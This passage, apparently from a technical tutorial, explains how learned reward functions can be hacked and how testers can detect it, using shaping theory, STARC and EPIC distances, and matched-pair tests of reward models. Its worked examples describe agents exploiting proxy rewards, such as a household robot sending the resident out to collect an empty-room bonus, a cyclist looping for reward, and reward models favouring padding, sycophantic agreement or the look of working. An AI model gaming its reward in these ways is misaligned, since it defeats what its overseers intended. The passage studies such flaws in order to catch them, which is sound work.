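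A bonus smaller than 0.3 can also put B ahead. Policy A leads by 1.39, and B collects the bonus over the equivalent of 8.1 undiscounted steps, so any bonus above about 0.17 is enough.

### Terms that cancel

Engineers often add rewards for progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. This is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Their answer starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

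F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it enters a state of higher potential and pays when it leaves. Over T steps, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes. If Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

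We can turn the learned bonus into a potential by setting Φ to 0.3 when nobody is in the room and to 0 otherwise. Under policy B, the resident leaves between steps 1 and 2, which gives the robot 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or 0.243 after discounting. On every later step the robot receives 0.27 − 0.30 = −0.03. After discounting, these penalties add up to −0.03 × 8.1 = −0.243, which cancels the initial gain. Policy A still has a return of 7.29 and policy B a return of 5.90.

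A task that ends needs a potential of zero in its final state. Otherwise, if the task stops after ten steps with the room empty, policy B keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.10. The formula also needs the γ. If an engineer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), B gains 0.27.

Ng and colleagues found that some well-known "bugs" in shaping came from rewards that didn't have the potential form. In one case from that period, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on each lap. A potential-based shaping reward gives the same total for a lap that ends where it began as for standing still for the same number of steps.

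For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the only terms of this form are those that depend on the prompt alone. They change the reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. A length bonus differs between answers to the same prompt, so it can change their ranking.

A potential passes the test because of its form, much as an explicit definition does in logic, so nobody has to search for a witness. Other additions can be harmless too, but only in particular environments. Ng and colleagues proved that for any added term that isn't a potential, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the original best policies is still best, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for an empty room raises policy B only to 6.71, so A stays ahead. But in a flat where sending the resident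 out delays the tidying by one step instead of two, B would earn 6.56 from tidiness and 0.81 from the bonus, and its total of 7.37 would beat A.

### Why almost no pair of rewards passes

The tester has two complete reward functions, the intended one and the learned one, and wants to know whether they ever disagree. The learned reward doesn't come divided into the intended reward and an addition. Requiring both functions to rank policies in exactly the same order may seem too strict, since a simpler reward could reasonably treat some policies as equal that the intended one ranks differently.

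Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability allows for this. A pair of rewards is hackable only if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do with A and B. A tie under one reward and a preference under the other doesn't make the pair hackable.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives eight policies. The intended reward assigns a value to each room, but the engineers use a simpler one.

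| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Values used | Pair in reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone, bedroom with kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic with bedroom, kitchen alone |

Leaving out a room or rounding its value is safe only if the omitted detail is small enough, and inspecting the simpler reward alone cannot show whether it is.

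Even the two safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and cleans nothing else. This policy earns 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the intended reward and 0 under the simpler one. The kitchen policy is therefore better under the intended reward but worse under the simpler one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

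When all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions avoid this problem only in trivial cases, where both rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it.

This is because J sums the rewards for every state and action, each weighted by its visit count, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. If the policy can change slightly in any way, the visit counts can shift in every direction the environment permits. Unless the same directions increase J under both rewards, some small shift raises J under one reward and lowers it under the other.

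Considering only good policies isn't enough, even though a competent learning algorithm won't stop at a bad one. The policies whose score is within ε of the best also contain an open set, however small ε is. So do nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite set of policies and any intended reward, there is another non-constant reward that orders the policies differently without reversing any pair. One can find it by gradually changing the intended reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward at the first such tie ranks them as equal without having reversed any pair.

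*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in order along the line, rank them in reverse, or tie them all. Two policies always lie on a line, so if A and B were the only options, any reward would agree with the intended one, reverse it, or tie A and B. The condition is easy to meet in practice, and the theorem's main conclusion still holds.

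The positive result shows only that a safe simplification exists. The learned reward may not be one, and the safe one may tie policies that the household wants to rank differently. A designer also can't freely choose which policies to tie. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, in which each action determines the next state. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of its four deterministic policies. In one order, always going to state 0 is worst, followed by staying put, always going to state 1, and switching every time. A reward function can tie the bottom two and keep the rest in order, but none can tie the middle two without tying all four or changing the order.

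Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy that does very well on the intended reward but badly on the learned one is no danger. They note, for example, that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable pair of reward functions also doesn't guarantee that hacking will occur. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the intended reward differs by less than some ε, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to arise in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which counts hacking only when optimising the learned reward produces a policy that does worse than a reference policy on the intended reward.

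An exact test that fails nearly every learned reward can't help a tester choose between them, so the tester needs to know how large the disagreement is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bounds the disagreement for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the simulator is wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and the simulator never misjudges the probability of what happens next by more than one percentage point. The bound then implies that if one policy's return is more than about 0.83 higher than another's in reality, it can't be more than about 0.83 lower in the simulator. A tester who ranks policies in simulation should allow for this kind of error before blaming the reward.

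### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues point out that a policy may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is correct, and may behave well even if the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks Z second. The policy picks X, so nobody notices the error until X becomes unavailable and the policy picks Z, the user's least preferred outcome.

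Comparing the numbers in the two reward functions directly doesn't work either. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by standardising both rewards before comparing them. In a small example, the robot decides at each step whether the resident will be in or out of the room at the next one, and it can tidy only while nobody is coming or going. The intended reward is 1 for a step on which the resident neither enters nor leaves, and 0 otherwise. We compare it with the same reward plus each of the two earlier additions, the bonus of 0.3 for a step that starts with the room empty and the same 0.3 used as a potential.

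1. *Remove shaping.* Pick any fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and let V(s) be its expected total from state s. Replace each reward by the average of r − V(s) + γV(s′) over the states s′ that may come next. Adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V by exactly Φ, so the two changes cancel. The averaging removes one further difference that can't affect the order of policies in a given environment, which is how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes when the expected reward stays the same.
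2. *Normalise.* Divide all the numbers by their overall size, here the square root of the sum of their squares. This removes differences of scale.
3. *Compare.* Measure the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers.

For the intended reward, V is 5 in both states, so the reward for a step on which the resident stays in becomes 1 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the reward before and after the first two operations.

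| The resident | Intended reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays in | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.35 | 1 → 0.50 |
| leaves | 0 → −0.50 | 0 → −0.35 | 0.27 → −0.50 |
| comes back | 0 → −0.50 | 0.3 → −0.61 | −0.3 → −0.50 |
| stays out | 1 → 0.50 | 1.3 → 0.61 | 0.97 → 0.50 |

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The reward with the potential ends up identical to the intended one, at distance 0. The reward with the bonus is at distance 0.26, on a scale where the opposite of the intended reward would be at distance 2.

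The distance also limits the damage. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under the learned reward. The regret is what this costs under the intended reward, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Let D be the distance between the two rewards, and let the range be the gap between the best and worst possible totals under the intended reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that there are positive constants L and U, which depend on the environment but not on the two rewards, such that

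L × range × D ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × D.

A small STARC distance guarantees low regret, because the distance gives an upper bound on regret. It also gives a lower bound, so a large distance means that some policy change that looks harmless under the learned reward substantially reduces the true reward. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

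The guarantee covers every change of policy, including those that a half-finished training run might make. In the example, keeping the resident in earns 10 under the intended reward, and sending the resident out for good earns 9. Sending the resident out for good is the best policy once the bonus is added, so complete optimisation lowers the intended reward by 1, a tenth of the range. But another policy sends the resident out, lets them back in on 9% of the steps when they are out, and immediately sends them out again. With the bonus, it scores 10.07, slightly above the 10 for keeping the resident in, yet it earns only 7.58 under the intended reward.

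### What EPIC leaves out

The earlier measure, EPIC, by Gleave and colleagues, also removes potentials by averaging over a fixed distribution of states and actions. It then converts the correlation ρ between the two rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, which is an advantage when the robot will later move to a flat nobody has modelled. Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound that holds even in unseen environments, provided the transitions used for the comparison cover those the best policies produce there.

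However, that bound grows with the size of the numbers in the reward function, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this size is a poor measure of how much a bad policy can lose. A reward can contain enormous numbers while the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Suppose two rewards assign the same huge values to transitions that can't happen in the flat, but different values to all those that can. Their correlation is high and their EPIC distance small, yet they may order the policies in opposite ways. EPIC distance therefore gives no upper bound on regret measured relative to the range of possible totals. It gives no lower bound either, because some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance but order the policies identically in every environment.

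Some of this comes from ignoring the environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments, because when actions have no effect, every policy gets the same return and regret is always zero.

In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret. A STARC distance with the same normalisation and final comparison reached 0.86, and the best choice of those two steps raised this to 0.87. With one combination of normalisation and comparison, the EPIC version fell to 0.05, so the steps after the removal of shaping can matter more than the removal itself.

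In large environments, a tester has to use samples to estimate the distance, and the estimates can be far too high. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated distances for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. A reward that differed from the intended one only by a potential had an estimated distance of about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the intended reward. These estimates are in the right order, so estimates like them can help testers choose between candidate rewards, but a fixed tolerance of 0.5 would have rejected the first reward despite its true distance of 0.

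### What people's choices leave open

A reward learned from human data contains some errors that no amount of that data could have ruled out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
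|---|---|
| The complete policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The complete policy of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potentials, and how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes |
| Comparisons of short clips, with occasional mistakes | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with occasional mistakes | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for transitions that can't be reached |
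| Comparisons of short clips, without mistakes | Rewards for impossible transitions, and at least the overall scale |

Mistakes are informative. If people choose the better clip 88% of the time, we can infer from the error rate how much better it is, but if they always choose it, we can tell only that it is better. The size of the difference matters in an environment with chance events, because the agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

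Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment the data came from. Potentials don't change the order of policies, and the reward for something that can't happen doesn't matter. But the ambiguity can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose half of a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed. One reward gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and another gives −9 for a success and 10 for a failure. Both average 0.5 per attempt, so no demonstration in this flat can distinguish them. Then the engineers fit a better gripper that succeeds nine times in ten. An attempt is now worth 0.9 under the first reward and −7.1 under the second.

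Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any expected value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The result applies to rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome. Comparing clips would distinguish the two cup rewards, because people see which attempts succeed, but it still doesn't constrain the rewards for outcomes that become possible only after the change. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the robot's surroundings or abilities change, using the new transition probabilities.

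All of this assumes that the model of human choice is right. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour usually assume that people act almost optimally and discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that research on behaviour suggests people instead discount hyperbolically, so their discount rate falls as the delay grows. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), uses a STARC distance to measure how such errors affect the inferred reward, and concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the reward.

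### Low error on the data

A reward model that predicts held-out human judgements well can still be unsafe to optimise. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that testing shows only that the reward is accurate on data like the test set, and that optimisation moves the agent away from such data.

The empty-room bonus shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the learned reward is correct except for the extra 0.3, and only one situation in a thousand in the test set has an empty room. The average error per situation is 0.0003, which most engineers would accept. But policy B spends every step from 2 onwards in an empty room and collects 2.43 from the error. The regret is 1.39, about a fifth of what policy A earns. More test data of the same kind would confirm the low average without revealing the problem. A tester would have to include situations that a policy could bring about and then stay in,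 even if they rarely occur now.

### Means that look like ends

People's judgements can contain a more systematic error, which is to favour a means as if it were the goal. Someone who believes that robots tidy faster in an empty room may prefer a clip in which the resident is leaving, although the goal is only a tidy room. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, people's choices made the ladder a source of reward because it led to the key.

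Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm this can do. Let r be the reward that expresses what people want for its own sake, and let V be the value function, which measures how much better than average the future looks from each state under the best policy. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

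(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. Most of the time the agent is in a common state with reward 0. From there it can eventually reach an instrumental state, which gives a reward of -1 per step, and from the instrumental state it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state for a long wait. People want the highest average reward per step, so the agent should pass through the instrumental state as quickly as possible.

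If M = 1,000 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full round lasts 102 steps and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one in a single number, giving M/20 = 50 for the instrumental state instead of −1. A full round then earns 1,050, or about 10.3 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 50 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy in this environment.

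The theorem shows that even a small degree of conflation can make the best policy under the learned reward earn −1, as long as the conflation stays above some fixed positive level, M is large enough and the waits are long enough. A large goal reward does not protect the agent from distraction, because it also raises the value of the state just before the goal, and even a small share of that value is a large reward for waiting there.

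Ordinary preference learning can produce the error in full. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, while the fitting procedure assumes they judge by reward alone. With unlimited data linking all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of actual reward and V. Marklund and colleagues still expect this mixture to cause severe misalignment.

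The value function is harmless when used as a potential. The agent then receives the differences in value between one state and the next, which add up to almost nothing over a long run, and it gains nothing by waiting. The value function does harm when the agent receives the full value at every step, just as the 0.3 changed the order of A and B only as a bonus per step. When a learned reward is high in a state that people value only for what it leads to, the tester should check whether the agent can stay in that state.

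The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition is probably too narrow for real systems. They expect the problem wherever the agent can't return often to the states that are good in themselves and can easily stay in a state that is promising but bad in itself. A tester can look for both conditions without knowing β. The household robot may meet them if it can clean thoroughly only once a week but can keep the resident out every day.

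### Finding something to compare with

Hackability, EPIC and STARC all compare the learned reward with the intended one. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the intended reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. If engineers could write it down, they would have little reason to learn it.

Engineers can sometimes build a substitute for the intended reward on part of the problem. EPIC and STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a learned reward to the intended one is at most the learned reward's distance to the substitute plus the substitute's distance to the intended reward. Suppose careful human judges score every situation in a small model of the living room, and the engineers have grounds to believe that these scores are within 0.05 of the intended reward. A learned reward at distance 0.10 from the scores is then at most 0.15 from the intended reward in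 the living room. The weak point of this bound is the 0.05, which the engineers cannot calculate.

The engineers can also compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several with different methods or data and grouping those that are close together, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be right. A large group is weaker evidence when all the data share a fault. If every training set shows tidy rooms without people, every method may learn the same bonus, and comparing the rewards won't reveal it.

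A comparison between successive versions is easier to defend, because the tester knows what the earlier version is and doesn't have to assume it was perfect. If an update was supposed to change only how the robot treats toys on the floor, a large distance between the versions on situations without toys means that the update changed something else. For a reward model that scores free text, testers can't even list the situations, so they mostly rely on controlled changes to individual inputs, which need no reference reward.

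## Testing a learned reward model with controlled changes

Suppose a company wants its language model to be polite and has fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. A tester can make an answer longer without changing how polite it is, then see whether the reward model's score changes. The two versions are a matched pair because they differ in one attribute while the intended concept stays the same.

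A full test needs many pairs. The tester lists attributes that might affect the score but don't belong to the concept, builds pairs for each one, and compares the average change in score with the tolerance in the screening document. If the change is too large, the engineers repair the reward model and the tester starts again with new pairs. Some pairs should differ only in politeness, to catch a reward model that gives every answer the same score, since it would pass all the other tests.

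### Candidates from preference data

A reward model learns from labelled comparisons, so unwanted attributes may already be visible in the labels. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads small batches of examples, without seeing which answers people preferred, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. A second model reviews the code, and *UNMASK* then runs every pattern on all the data.

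The odds of winning are the number of answers that won divided by the number that lost. An odds ratio divides the odds for answers with the pattern by the odds for answers without it. The program keeps a pattern if its odds ratio is at least 1.5, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and both findings hold on the 30% of the data that the program set aside.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences with six parts. Some of the patterns that survived are below. For patterns associated with losing, the ratio compares the odds of losing.

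| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt concerns personal information | winning | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | winning | 25.5 |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | winning | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | losing | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | winning | 2.83 |
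| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | losing | 2.00 |

A feature can have an odds ratio above 1 even when most answers with that feature don't win. Square brackets in a maths answer had an odds ratio of 2.19, but only 35% of the answers with brackets won. These figures imply that about 20% of the answers without brackets won.

The largest ratio may not indicate a fault, because the safety labels are probably meant to reward refusing to give out somebody's personal information. The apology is a better candidate for a fault, because a refusal can be just as safe without one. Length is another candidate. Ravuru and Srivastava count their result as a rediscovery of the well-known link between length and reward, but the direction is unexpected, because long answers do worse in their data.

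They didn't test a reward model on these patterns, and a pattern in the data needn't affect the model. They experimented with text classifiers, editing patterns out and measuring the change in the prediction. One pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 had no reliable effect on either of two classifiers. In film reviews, they could test 13 patterns this way, and none affected the classifier.

The search also misses anything that a line of code can't express, such as a flattering tone. In the benchmark's section on following precise instructions, none of 95 patterns survived, and the search can't show whether this is because the labels are clean or because the patterns are too crude. The search also can't detect the effect of attributes that never vary. If every answer in the data is in English, no pattern will show how the reward model treats Welsh.

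### Candidates from explanations of the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reward model's scores instead of human labels. It trains a small language model to compare two answers to the same prompt and describe what the higher-scoring one does that the other doesn't. To check a description, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues then trained the explainer further to favour the kind of description that passes.

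In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored two wrong answers. It gave 4.8 to the one that answered v = 24 and showed its working, and 2.4 to the one that answered v = 4 and showed none. Removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. The model rewards the appearance of working even when the working is wrong.

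Most descriptions fail the check. Across three reward models, descriptions from the trained explainers passed in both directions 38% to 48% of the time, and those from GPT-4o without this training passed 35% to 38% of the time. If rewriting pushed scores up or down at random, a description could still pass about a quarter of the time. A single pass is therefore only a reason to test the behaviour on other answers.

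He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six behaviours that a policy might exploit. They illustrate each behaviour by rewriting the same short answer, which tells a user to expect about 70% accuracy from an updated model.

| Behaviour | What the rewritten answer does |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the 70% figure in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Uses "anticipate" and "approximately" |
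| Mirroring | Repeats the earlier 68% result from the question |
| Broadening | Brings up precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

If the intended concept includes accuracy, the last rewrite doesn't form a matched pair, because nothing in the question supports the 80–90% figure. Mirroring might also be part of the concept, since repeating a customer's problem can be courteous. He and colleagues used a language model to decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality. For a screen, that decision should follow from the written concept.

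Fifty pairs is also a small sample. A behaviour that appears in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the 50. Because the explainer describes differences between the two answers, it will also miss whatever they share.

### Candidates from inside the reward model

With access to the weights, a tester can also look at how the reward model computes its score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for this. The reward models it covers are language models with a different last step. They turn a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers h (4,096 of them in one case) and compute the score as

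r = w·h + b,

which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

To study confidence, for example, the library compares the model's activations on more and less confident text and extracts a direction v that separates them. It then adds αv to the activations for six values of α between −2 and 2 and records the score for each. The slope of this dose-response curve is the change in score per unit of α.

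Nadaf applied the method to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. On Skywork, the curves were almost perfectly straight. ArmoRM's slopes were about 1% as large as Skywork's, but its scores are also about 1% as large in general. On a test of helpfulness, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Dividing each model's slopes by its own gap allows a rough comparison.

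| Concept | Skywork slope | Share of gap | ArmoRM slope | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.002 | 16% | 0.0034 | 4% |
| Verbosity | 0.911 | 14% | −0.0032 | −4% |
| Helpfulness | 0.847 | 13% | 0.0079 | 10% |
| Formality | 0.825 | 13% | 0.0040 | 5% |
| Confidence | 0.766 | 12% | 0.0063 | 8% |
| Hedging | 0.711 | 11% | 0.0063 | 8% |

Agreement has the steepest slope on Skywork, which would matter if the model is supposed to correct users who are wrong. ArmoRM responds most to helpfulness and slightly penalises verbosity. The comparison is only rough, because one unit of α may not mean the same thing in both models. ArmoRM also combines 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt, but the library approximates this combination with a simple average.

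The individual slopes may also be unreliable. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raise Skywork's score. Their directions probably share something else, such as the difference between a fuller sentence and a barer one. Another test in the same library had the opposite result. When Nadaf gave Skywork ready-made pairs of answers, it scored the longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions lower. That test used only two or three pairs per attribute, so it isn't conclusive either.

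A component's share of the score is even less reliable evidence of how much it matters. The last step is a sum, so the library can divide the score exactly among the network's components. In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity with that from the rejected answer had almost no effect. The same replacement in a first-layer component changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf ranked 64 components by contribution and by the effect of replacement, using three examples per model. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

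This approach can only test concepts that somebody has named, and it needs the weights, which companies rarely publish for the reward models they train with. Adding a direction may put the network into a state that no text would produce. Of the three sources, explanations are probably the best place to start, because each candidate has already changed the score of a real answer at least once. Searching the preference data as well is cheap, and Ravuru and Srivastava spent less than $3 on model calls for one such search.

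### Why one rewrite can mislead

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers is not enough to test a candidate such as length, because long answers may also be better informed or more carefully written. The tester could instead ask a language model to lengthen each answer and change nothing else, but the model will usually change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they asked for.

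They showed the effect using whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

Reber and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to revise the first rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The second rewrite began with "It", had no typos and scored −5.6. The two rewrites have the same score because both have the corrected spelling.

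In symbols, let R be the score and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of answer y with and without the attribute. The estimated effect on one answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The tester averages these differences over all the answers. Reporting the two groups separately is also useful, because padding a short answer may change its score more than trimming a long one.

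As Reber and colleagues misspelt more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They also tested double rewrites on a classifier that should respond only to whether a review is positive, and correctly found almost no effect of length.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that a rewrite has the same side effects in either direction, and that these side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Corrected typos fit the first assumption, but changing the length can easily violate it. A model may add an example when it lengthens an answer and delete one when it shortens an answer. The example then appears in only one of the two versions, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel its effect.

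Someone therefore has to read a sample of the pairs and check that the concept stayed fixed. In an audit of 100 edits from their classifier experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that 94 had kept the correct label. More precise instructions also help. He et al. first have a model find the passage that shows the behaviour, then ask for changes only to that passage. On a ten-point scale for how cleanly a rewrite removed a behaviour, this raised the average from 8.0 to 9.3 according to one judge model and from 8.4 to 9.2 according to another.

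Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models of 2024 and found a much larger effect of length when they compared averages than when they used double rewrites. They concluded that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it.

### How large is the difference?

Suppose the tester has 200 pairs of equally polite answers, one longer than the other. The longer version scores 0.12 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057, which gives a 95% interval of

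0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 0.01 to 0.23.

The interval excludes zero, so the reward model probably gives longer answers higher rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for people's choices, gives σ(0.12) ≈ 0.53, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the longer of two equally polite answers 53% of the time instead of 50%. The ends of the interval correspond to about 50% and 56%.

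Whether 53% is acceptable depends on the tolerance. If the screening document sets it at 55%, the largest acceptable lead is 0.20. The average is below that limit, but the interval extends past it, so the test neither shows a violation nor rules one out. With about 385 pairs and the same average, the upper end of the interval would fall to 0.20. With 20,000 pairs, even a lead of 0.02 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, although it corresponds to a preference of only 50.5%, well within that tolerance. The tolerance should be stricter if a policy will train on the score, because training can magnify a small effect.

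The probability of 0.53 also holds only if the scores are on the scale the formula requires. In Nadaf's helpfulness test, 0.12 is about 2% of Skywork's average gap between preferred and rejected answers, but it is larger than ArmoRM's average gap. When the scale is in doubt, it makes more sense to express the tolerance as a share of each model's average gap.

Individual pairs can differ widely from the average. If the differences in the example follow a bell curve, the shorter answer gets the higher reward in about 44% of pairs. Perhaps length raises the reward for replies to complaints and lowers it for replies to simple questions, in which case the tester should report the two separately.

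The interval is also too narrow if the pairs aren't independent, for instance because the tester made ten pairs from each of 20 prompts. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts allows for this. The tester draws 20 prompts at random, allowing repeats, averages the differences for those prompts, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. When comparing explainers, He and colleagues resample whole pairs of answers in this way, since each pair supplies three explanations.

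### Many attributes, or no failures

A tester who checks 40 harmless attributes at the usual 5% level should expect two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ravuru and Srivastava use, should keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of the flagged attributes on average. The tester first computes a p-value for each attribute, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/40, and flags the first k attributes.

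The length effect in the example has a p-value of about 0.034, which is convincing enough if length was the only attribute tested. If length was one of 40 attributes, the procedure would flag it only if it flagged at least 28 in total. A tester could still measure length again with new pairs. New pairs are a good idea even for flagged attributes, because picking the largest effects from a long list tends to exaggerate them.

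A pair fails if its two scores differ by more than the tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding no failures in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 1.5% after 200 pairs with no failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs.

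This limit applies only to pairs like those in the test. If every pair changes length by adding the same stock phrase, the result is weak evidence about other ways of padding an answer. Reward models can also pass a keyword test yet still give biased answers higher scores.

### How much of the score the concept explains

In logic, a definition is eliminable if ground terms can replace the new word everywhere. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is the share of its score that features of the concept can explain. For politeness, the features might include a greeting, the absence of insults and a human rating of tone. The tester fits a formula that predicts the score from these features, then applies it to answers that weren't used for fitting:

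share explained = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the scores).

If the result is 0.7, the features can stand in for most of the score, and 30% of the variance is left over.

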